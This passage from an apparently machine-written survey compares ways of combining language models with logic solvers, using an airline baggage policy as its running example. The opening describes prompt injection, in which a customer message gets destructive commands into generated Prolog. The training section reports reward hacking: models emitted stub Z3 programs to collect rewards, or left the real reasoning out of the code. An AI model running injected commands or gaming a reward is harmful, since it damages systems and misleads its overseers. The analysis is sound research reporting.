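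Generated programs can also do damage, because Prolog can delete files and start other programs, and a customer could write a message that tricks the model into adding such a command. PrologMCP runs each session in its own process and screens the program's text, but Mensfelt and colleagues warn that this screening "is not a security boundary". They plan to run programs in isolated containers. Until then, an operator who needs that protection would have to set it up separately.

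A fixed rule program largely avoids this risk. In Nair and colleagues' system, the model returns a list of facts in a set format and ordinary software converts them for Clingo, so the model writes no code while a customer is waiting. A model did write the policy program, but a person can inspect that program once before anyone uses it. With rules in the prompt, a malicious message can still produce a wrong answer, but a model without tools can't delete a file.

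### When a program fails

When the solver returns no answer, the system can guess, abstain or ask a model to reason from the text. *NL2LOGIC* notes that Logic-LM has two such backups, a random guess and chain-of-thought reasoning.

Suppose 1,000 questions each have three possible answers, 80% of the programs run, and 90% of those are right. Suppose also that a prompted model would get 70% of the remaining questions right. The choices compare as follows:

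| When the program fails | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 787 | 213 | 0 |
| Abstain | 720 | 80 | 200 |
| Reason from the text | 860 | 140 | 0 |

Guessing makes sense only in a benchmark. It adds 67 correct answers and 133 wrong ones, and nobody can tell them apart. A guess at a baggage fee would almost never be right, because the fee could be any amount.

Reasoning from the text gives the most correct answers, but it adds 60 wrong ones compared with abstaining. The 70% accuracy may be optimistic, since questions that are hard to translate are often hard to answer. At the assumed full prices and with short replies, sending 20% of airline questions to the prompted model roughly doubles the program's cost, from $2.30 to $4.68 per thousand questions. The airline must also keep the prompt up to date and test it alongside the program.

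The cost of abstaining includes the time someone then spends answering the question. If each abstention takes $5 of an agent's time, 200 abstentions cost $1,000, hundreds of times the model's bill. Abstaining can still be the right choice when a wrong answer is expensive, as with some of the tax errors. The system for mathematics problems described in *Moxia* (2026) abstains as soon as it has low confidence in a translation and spends no tokens on recovery.

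Stricter checks leave more questions unanswered. Ramírez and Alvarez tested a version that rejected any translation it could not fully trace to the text, without trying to correct it. With Qwen3 4B, it rejected 74% of the problems in the earlier table and answered about 97% of the rest correctly, so it solved only 25% of all the problems. Correcting the translations instead raised that share to 93%. The strict version decided what to reject partly by comparing translations with the benchmark's known constraints. A business would not have these for a new question, so its own filter would let through more mistakes.

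### When the rules or the model change

The break-even count starts over with each new version of the policy. If the airline changes its fees every month and re-encodes the whole policy at 500,000 tokens, it needs 48 questions a month to recover the tokens. If it also pays $500 for a review each time, it needs about 52,000 questions a month, before any discount for caching. Changing only the affected lines is cheaper, and the airline can then rerun its saved test cases. But as the British Nationality Act project found, a small change in the text can require changes throughout a program.

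With rules in the prompt, the airline only has to paste in the new text and test its effect on other questions. The two designs may therefore need similar test cases, but with rules in the prompt the airline doesn't have to encode the change.

The prompted design depends much more on its model. The model does all the interpretation and inference, so a new version can change any answer even when the policy stays the same. A company that rents a model through the internet may have to switch when the supplier retires the old version. To fix a particular error in the model's reasoning, the company can only reword the prompt and test again, whereas it could correct a line of Clingo directly.

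The same model's scores can change with the settings and the prompt, as GPT-5.1's did on the hard airline cases between the two papers by Dou and colleagues.

Translate-and-solve doesn't remove this dependence if a model writes a new program for each question. Lam and colleagues reran SatLM's test and found that a change in how the model writes programs can stop most of them from running.

A fixed rule program limits dependence on a language model to fact extraction. Three of the four models that Nair and colleagues paired with the airline program scored similarly, so an airline could switch among them without changing its rules. The fourth, Granite 4.1 8B, did much worse, so the airline would still have to test each replacement.

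An organisation can also download a model, as Ramírez and Alvarez did on their laptop, and keep the same version for as long as it likes. No supplier can then change the model or its price. The organisation has to provide the hardware and maintain the software that runs the model, and gives up the strongest commercial models, which are available only as a service.

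## Systems that share the work between model and solver

LINC and chain of thought mostly failed on different problems, which is one reason to share the work between model and solver. A fixed rule program with fact extraction is one way to do so. Four other arrangements divide the work differently:

| Arrangement | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| A solver checks a model's answer | Encoded rules, a question and the model's answer | A verdict on the answer |
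| A solver checks an agent's action | Encoded rules and the proposed action | Permission or refusal |
| A solver combines a model's judgements | Encoded rules and a probability for each vague condition | A probability for each rule's conclusion |
| A router picks the method | A question | A choice of solver, then that solver's answer |

### Checking an answer against encoded rules

Suppose an airline's chatbot tells a traveller, "Your first bag is free because you are a gold member." To check the reply, a model translates it and the question into formulas, and a solver compares these with the airline's encoded policy. Amazon Web Services sells this as Automated Reasoning checks.

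AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) shows the setup for a mortgage policy. The customer uploads a document of up to about 100 pages, and the service turns it into rules and variables, such as the down payment and the credit score. The customer then enters sample questions and answers with the verdict each should get, and can rerun these tests whenever the policy changes. There are three verdicts:

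- **Valid:** the answer is correct under the policy.
- **Invalid:** the answer contradicts the policy.
- **Satisfiable:** the answer could be true or false, depending on something not yet stated.

If the translation of the chatbot's reply includes the Basic fare, the verdict should be invalid. If the model doesn't identify the cheapest ticket as Basic, the verdict should be satisfiable, because the policy allows a free bag on some fares and not on others. The chatbot can then ask about the fare or rewrite its reply.

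The check can't verify whether the reply describes the customer correctly. If the chatbot wrongly states that the traveller has a more expensive fare, and the translation treats this as a fact, a free bag follows from the policy and the reply passes. The method also needs precise rules. HKU SPACE's *build verifiable explainability into financial services workflows with automated reasoning checks* (2025), a repost of an AWS article, warns that the method does not suit subjective decisions that require human judgement.

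### What the 99% figure measures

AWS advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy". Its *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) describes this as accuracy "at detecting correct responses", and its *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) still gives the 99% figure. A buyer could easily think this means the service recognises 99 of every 100 correct answers.

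*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper behind the service, measures something narrower. It reports a *soundness* above 99%, meaning the system almost never declares a wrong answer valid. Where correctness matters most, the system translates each statement several times and checks whether the translations are equivalent.

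The check's usefulness depends on how many correct replies it certifies, as well as on its soundness. Suppose a chatbot gives 800 correct replies and 200 wrong ones, and the checker certifies 2 of the wrong ones. Its false positive rate is 1% whether it certifies 780 of the correct replies or only 80. In the second case, staff would have to look at the 918 uncertified replies. Requiring more translations to agree should reduce wrong certifications, but it will also leave more correct replies uncertified.

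*Position* (2026) argues for putting a solver at the end of every such system. It allows a model to translate the text into formulas, because the solver's final check is still sound, whereas a second model acting as judge gives only a probable verdict. But the model's translation can be wrong, so the error rate of the whole system has to be measured, which is why AWS advertises 99% and not 100%.

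A solver can also check the steps that lead to an answer. *VeriCoT* (2025) describes a system in which a model translates each step of a chain of thought into logic, using the vocabulary of earlier steps. If the model can't express a step such as "Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023", it adds new terms and tries again, up to three times. If it still fails, the system marks the step as untranslatable, so the reader knows which parts of the argument the solver didn't check.

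### Checking an agent's action before it runs

An airline can correct a chatbot's wrong reply more easily than it can undo a refund or restore a deleted record. When a model works as an agent, software can therefore check each proposed action against a formal policy before carrying it out. The facts for this check can come from the airline's booking system instead of a model's reading of a message, which removes one source of error.

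Here is a rule for waiving the baggage fee in Rego, the language of Open Policy Agent, a program that many companies use to decide such requests:

```
default allow := false

allow if {
    input.action == "waive_bag_fee"
    input.status == "gold"
    input.fare != "basic"
}
```

The first line refuses any action that no rule allows. If the request leaves out the fare, the program can't evaluate the last condition, so it refuses the waiver. If the author had written `not input.fare == "basic"`, a missing fare would satisfy the condition, as with negation as failure in Clingo, and the agent could waive the fee.

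*Prose2Policy (P2P)* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) has a model write such rules from ordinary sentences. The system first splits "Nurses are allowed to read prescriptions, but they are not allowed to change them" into two rules. For each rule, the model identifies the decision, the person, the action, the resource, and any condition or purpose. The system checks these against the organisation's list of valid values and stops if the person, action or resource is missing. It then generates, compiles and tests the Rego code.

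They tried it on 485 access rules:

| Stage | Number of rules |
|---|---|
| Given to the system | 485 |
| Accepted as clear enough to translate | 389 |
| Compiled | 371 |
| Passed a test with a request the rule should refuse | 367 |
| Passed a test with a request the rule should allow | 305 |

Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy report these results as a compile rate of 95.3% and test pass rates of 98.9% for refusing a request and 82.2% for allowing one. Of all 485 rules, 63% produced code that passed the test for allowing a request. The 98.9% is weak evidence, because code that refused every request would pass all of those tests.

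The system also writes the tests from the same extracted parts as the code. If the model mistakes "read" for "change", the test will contain the same error and the code will pass. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy blame most of the failures on the tests rather than the code. They plan to separate test writing from code writing, for example by using a different model to write the tests.

The 96 rules that the system rejected also matter. A missing permission only stops someone from working until an administrator adds it, but a missing prohibition can be more serious. If the system keeps "Staff may read patient records" but rejects "Interns may not read psychiatric records", interns can read psychiatric records.

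Reviewers easily miss access policies that allow too much. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) found that language models explain such policies fluently but can't work out precisely what those policies permit. The paper's tool computes which requests a policy allows and describes those requests in readable form. On the hardest task in a user study, it raised people's accuracy in reviewing policy changes from 39% to 93%.

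Other systems use proofs to reduce what a person has to check. In *interwhen* (2026), a model writes a formal specification of the policy and a checker for each rule, with a Lean proof that the checker matches the specification. A person then only has to compare the specification with the policy text. The guarantees in *LEANGUARD* (2026) also hold only relative to the formal policy and to trusted information about the current situation, since an agent that could fill in the fare could get any waiver approved.

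### When no plan obeys every rule

A yes-or-no compliance check doesn't help an agent when every way of reaching an urgent goal breaks some rule. Tummala and Inclezan (2025), in *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, address this with answer set programming. A person writes the policy, with a penalty for each violation, and the solver looks for the plan with the lowest total penalty and lists the rules that plan breaks. The method doesn't use a language model, but it could choose among actions that one proposes.

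The policy language distinguishes actions that are permitted, prohibited and unspecified. It also lets one rule override another, much as baggage rule 3 overrides rule 2. If two rules conflict and neither takes priority, the program has two answer sets, one permitting the action and one prohibiting it. Two answer sets usually mean the policy has a flaw, which someone can fix before an agent relies on it.

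In their example, a self-driving car has to cross a small town, and each violation adds one to three penalty points. One route goes through a "Do not enter" street and then along a road with a 45 mph limit. A plan that takes this route gets three points for the street, plus three for speeding if the car drives the second road at 65 mph instead of 45. An earlier version of the framework ignored the rules in emergencies and treated the two plans as equally good because they had the same number of steps.

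The result depends on the penalties. Failing to stop for people crossing the road initially carries a three-point penalty, the same as entering the wrong street, so the solver could choose either. Tummala and Inclezan later refine that penalty and say that experts in ethics and traffic rules should set such values in practice.

### Combining uncertain judgements

It is often unclear whether an injury was accidental or a message is harmful, but an ordinary logic program requires the model to answer yes or no. *PL-Guard* (Chatterji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead passes the uncertainty to the rules. It screens a chatbot's replies for those that help with a harmful request or refuse a harmless one.

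For each condition in the policy, such as "the request is harmful" or "the reply refuses", a model reads the request and the draft reply. The system doesn't ask for an explanation. It takes the probabilities that the model gives to "True" and "False" as its next word and calculates:

```
score = P(True) / (P(True) + P(False))
```

ProbLog, a version of Prolog that works with probabilities, then applies the rules. One rule concludes that the chatbot has refused a harmless request if the context is benign and the reply refuses. When someone asked "How do I blow up a balloon?", the chatbot drafted a refusal. The model scored the refusal at 0.867 and the benign context at 0.621. ProbLog multiplied these to get about 0.54, above the threshold of 0.5, so the system told the chatbot to answer.

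Multiplying the scores treats the two judgements as independent, which they may not be. It also makes rules with many conditions hard to trigger. Two conditions that each score 0.7 give 0.49, so the rule falls below the threshold even though the model rates each condition as probably true.

Adding more rules has the opposite problem if the system computes the probability that at least one applies. Eight independent rules with a probability of 0.1 each would give 57%. PL-Guard avoids this by acting on only the strongest rule, and it checks for harmful replies before needless refusals.

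Chatterji and colleagues tested the system on 250 harmless and 200 harmful requests, using Microsoft's Phi-3 for every method. A different model, from the Qwen family, judged the final replies:

| | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests helped | Seconds per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 2.0% | 22.0% | 12 |
| Policy in the prompt | 33.2% | 0.0% | 15 |
| A model judges the reply | 5.2% | 6.0% | 33 |
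| PL-Guard | 14.4% | 0.5% | 30 |

PL-Guard helped with 11 fewer harmful requests than the model judge did, but refused 23 more harmless ones. Which system is better depends on what the chatbot does. Expanding the policy from 4 conditions to 16 lowered both error rates, but expanding it further to 24 changed neither.

PL-Guard's 0.5% is one request out of 200. That request is probably the one Chatterji and colleagues describe in detail, in which someone asked how to get another person's official record. The model scored the request's harmfulness at only 0.060, so the rules allowed it, and the chatbot referred the person to the appropriate government office, which was arguably a safe reply. The scores make it easy to see that the rules worked as written and that the policy had no condition about other people's records.

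The scores are not *calibrated*, so conditions that score 0.7 may not be true 70% of the time. The chatbot writes the final reply itself and can ignore the recommendation.

Part of the benefit of this arrangement comes from stating the conditions more precisely. *PolicyGuard* (2026) tests a system for contract review in which a model looks for evidence of each condition and a formal rule decides whether the contract complies. When a model made the decision itself, it was right 76.1% of the time with the company's original policy and 84.4% with a more precise version. PolicyGuard reached 93.4%, and 97% of its decisions were identical across ten runs.

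### Routing questions

Neither design is best for every question, so software could send each question to the one likely to do better. *SymbolLKG* includes a router, but it chooses among three solvers (Z3, Prover9 and Pyke) and never has the model answer directly. The router uses the rules and constraints in a graph that a model has built from the text, sending ordering and arithmetic to Z3 and general logical statements to Prover9.

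On 500 problems from five sets, the router picked the expected solver 86% of the time. It did so for every problem in the two sets meant for Z3, but for only 53% of the problems in PrOntoQA, which was meant for Pyke. The full system still solved every PrOntoQA problem, so Prover9 apparently worked as well as Pyke there.

SymbolLKG averaged 78.7% across the five sets, compared with 74.5% for Logic-LM and 69.6% for chain of thought. This is weak evidence for routing because the model differs as well as the method. SymbolLKG ran on Llama 3.3 70B, while the gaps between the other two methods' scores on ProofWriter and LogicalDeduction match, to a hundredth of a point, those published for GPT-4 in 2023. SymbolLKG also took about two minutes per problem, which is far too long for a customer with a baggage question.

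A router that sends each question to either a solver or the model's direct reasoning would need to predict which would fail. It could start by sending long searches and fee calculations to the solver, and short deductions and vague conditions to the model. But a short question can depend on a difficult rule, as a question about the cheapest ticket does in the baggage case, so a router that relied on surface features such as length would sometimes pick the wrong method.

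Naik and colleagues' system rerouted questions after its reusable solvers failed, which is easier than predicting failures. But where software can't test the answers, as with baggage fees, a system can reroute only the questions whose programs fail to run.

### Training a model to call a solver

A solver can also help train models, including translators. In reinforcement learning, software scores a model's attempts and adjusts the model to make high-scoring ones more likely. If the score depends on a solver, the model may learn to use the solver well, or it may learn to get a high score without using the solver well.

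Mellgren, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2025), in *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool*, trained a model with 3 billion parameters on school mathematics problems. They varied the prompt and what the score rewarded. The table shows results on 375 problems, with up to 20 attempts at each to get a program that returned a number. The last column is the share of programs that contained actual reasoning in Prolog, meaning at least one predicate of the model's own and one arithmetic constraint:

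| Prompt | Score rewarded | Correct | Reasoning in Prolog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number the steps | Right answers, syntax and format | 89.9% | 1.6% |
| Review the reasoning before writing code | The same, plus program structure and similarity to a reference | 87.7% | 91.5% |
| Define every number as a named predicate | Right answers, syntax and format | 66.9% | 94.7% |

The most accurate version worked out the problem in English and used Prolog only for the last calculation. In the baggage case, this would mean deciding in English that rule 3 applies, then having Prolog add 40 + 100. An auditor who reran that program would learn nothing about rule 3.

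Mellgren and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between accuracy and auditability. The version in the second row was only about two points less accurate, which suggests that the trade-off can be small. However, its programs may not match the problem's meaning, because the structure test doesn't check for that. All these models still need Prolog when they are used.

*SAT-RL* (Sun and Meel, 2026) rewards a model for its formulas as well as its answers. In each training puzzle, the model must decide whether a set of constraints can all hold at once. Each puzzle began as a formula, so Z3 can test whether the model's formula is equivalent to the original. The model gets 1 point for an equivalent formula and 1 point for a correct answer. It gets nothing for "I don't know" and loses slightly more than 1 point for a wrong answer, so guessing between yes and no loses points on average.

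After training on worked examples and then with these rewards, Qwen3.5 9B got 97.2% of new puzzles of this kind right, compared with 93.0% for Claude Sonnet 5 without the training. Qwen scored 14.1% before training, but that is a poor measure of its reasoning because fewer than a fifth of its replies gave an answer in a form the software could read. On a varied collection of other puzzles, Qwen's accuracy rose from 33.9% to 59.9%, below Claude Sonnet 5's 72.5%.

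Without the reward for equivalent formulas, the model sometimes wrote a program that only loaded Z3 and printed a message, which was enough to earn the small reward for code that ran. Accuracy fell to 91.2%, and the share of formulas equivalent to the original fell from 94.0% to 80.6%.

The trained model still calls a solver for each new puzzle. The method also requires a correct formula for every training problem. These are easy to get when the puzzles are generated from formulas, but producing them for statutes takes a lot of work.

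### Training a model to reason without the solver

*Rewarding Novel Deductions* (Ali, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the solver only in training. The model writes each step of its reasoning in English and as a formula, and Z3 checks the formula. A step earns a reward if it follows from the clues and adds something new.

Suppose Ann, Bob and Carl each own a different pet, a dog, a cat or a fish, and a clue rules out the dog and the cat for Ann. Z3 would classify these steps as follows:

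| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Ann owns the fish | Follows from the clue and is new |
| Bob does not own the fish | Correct, but already follows from the previous step |
| No two people own the same pet | Correct, but part of the puzzle's setup |
| Bob owns the fish | Contradicts the clue |

Without the requirement that steps be new, a model could collect rewards by repeating what it already knew. The table compares the share of large logic grid puzzles and smaller ones solved, over 700 in all, before training, after training that rewarded only answers and their format, and after training that also rewarded steps. For the first two, it gives the better of two prompts:

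| | Before training | Answers rewarded | Steps rewarded too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 31.9% | 38.6% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 24.0% | 67.3% | 73.7% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 18.7% | 49.0% | 55.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50.4% | 70.9% | 77.9% |

Rewarding steps also made the reasoning shorter. Qwen3 4B averaged 22 steps on the puzzles it solved, compared with 35 without the reward for new steps. In its failed attempts, contradictions fell from 6.8 to 0.5 per 100 steps.

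Z3 checks the steps against the model's own translation of the clues, so a model that misreads a clue can earn rewards for deductions from the wrong puzzle. The reward for a correct final answer limits this, because a misread clue will usually lead to a wrong answer.

These models answer without a solver, so users don't have to install or maintain one. Users also lose the solver's guarantee, and the best of these models failed on more than a fifth of the puzzles. But the trained model still writes a formula beside each English step, so users who want the solver's check can run those formulas through Z3.
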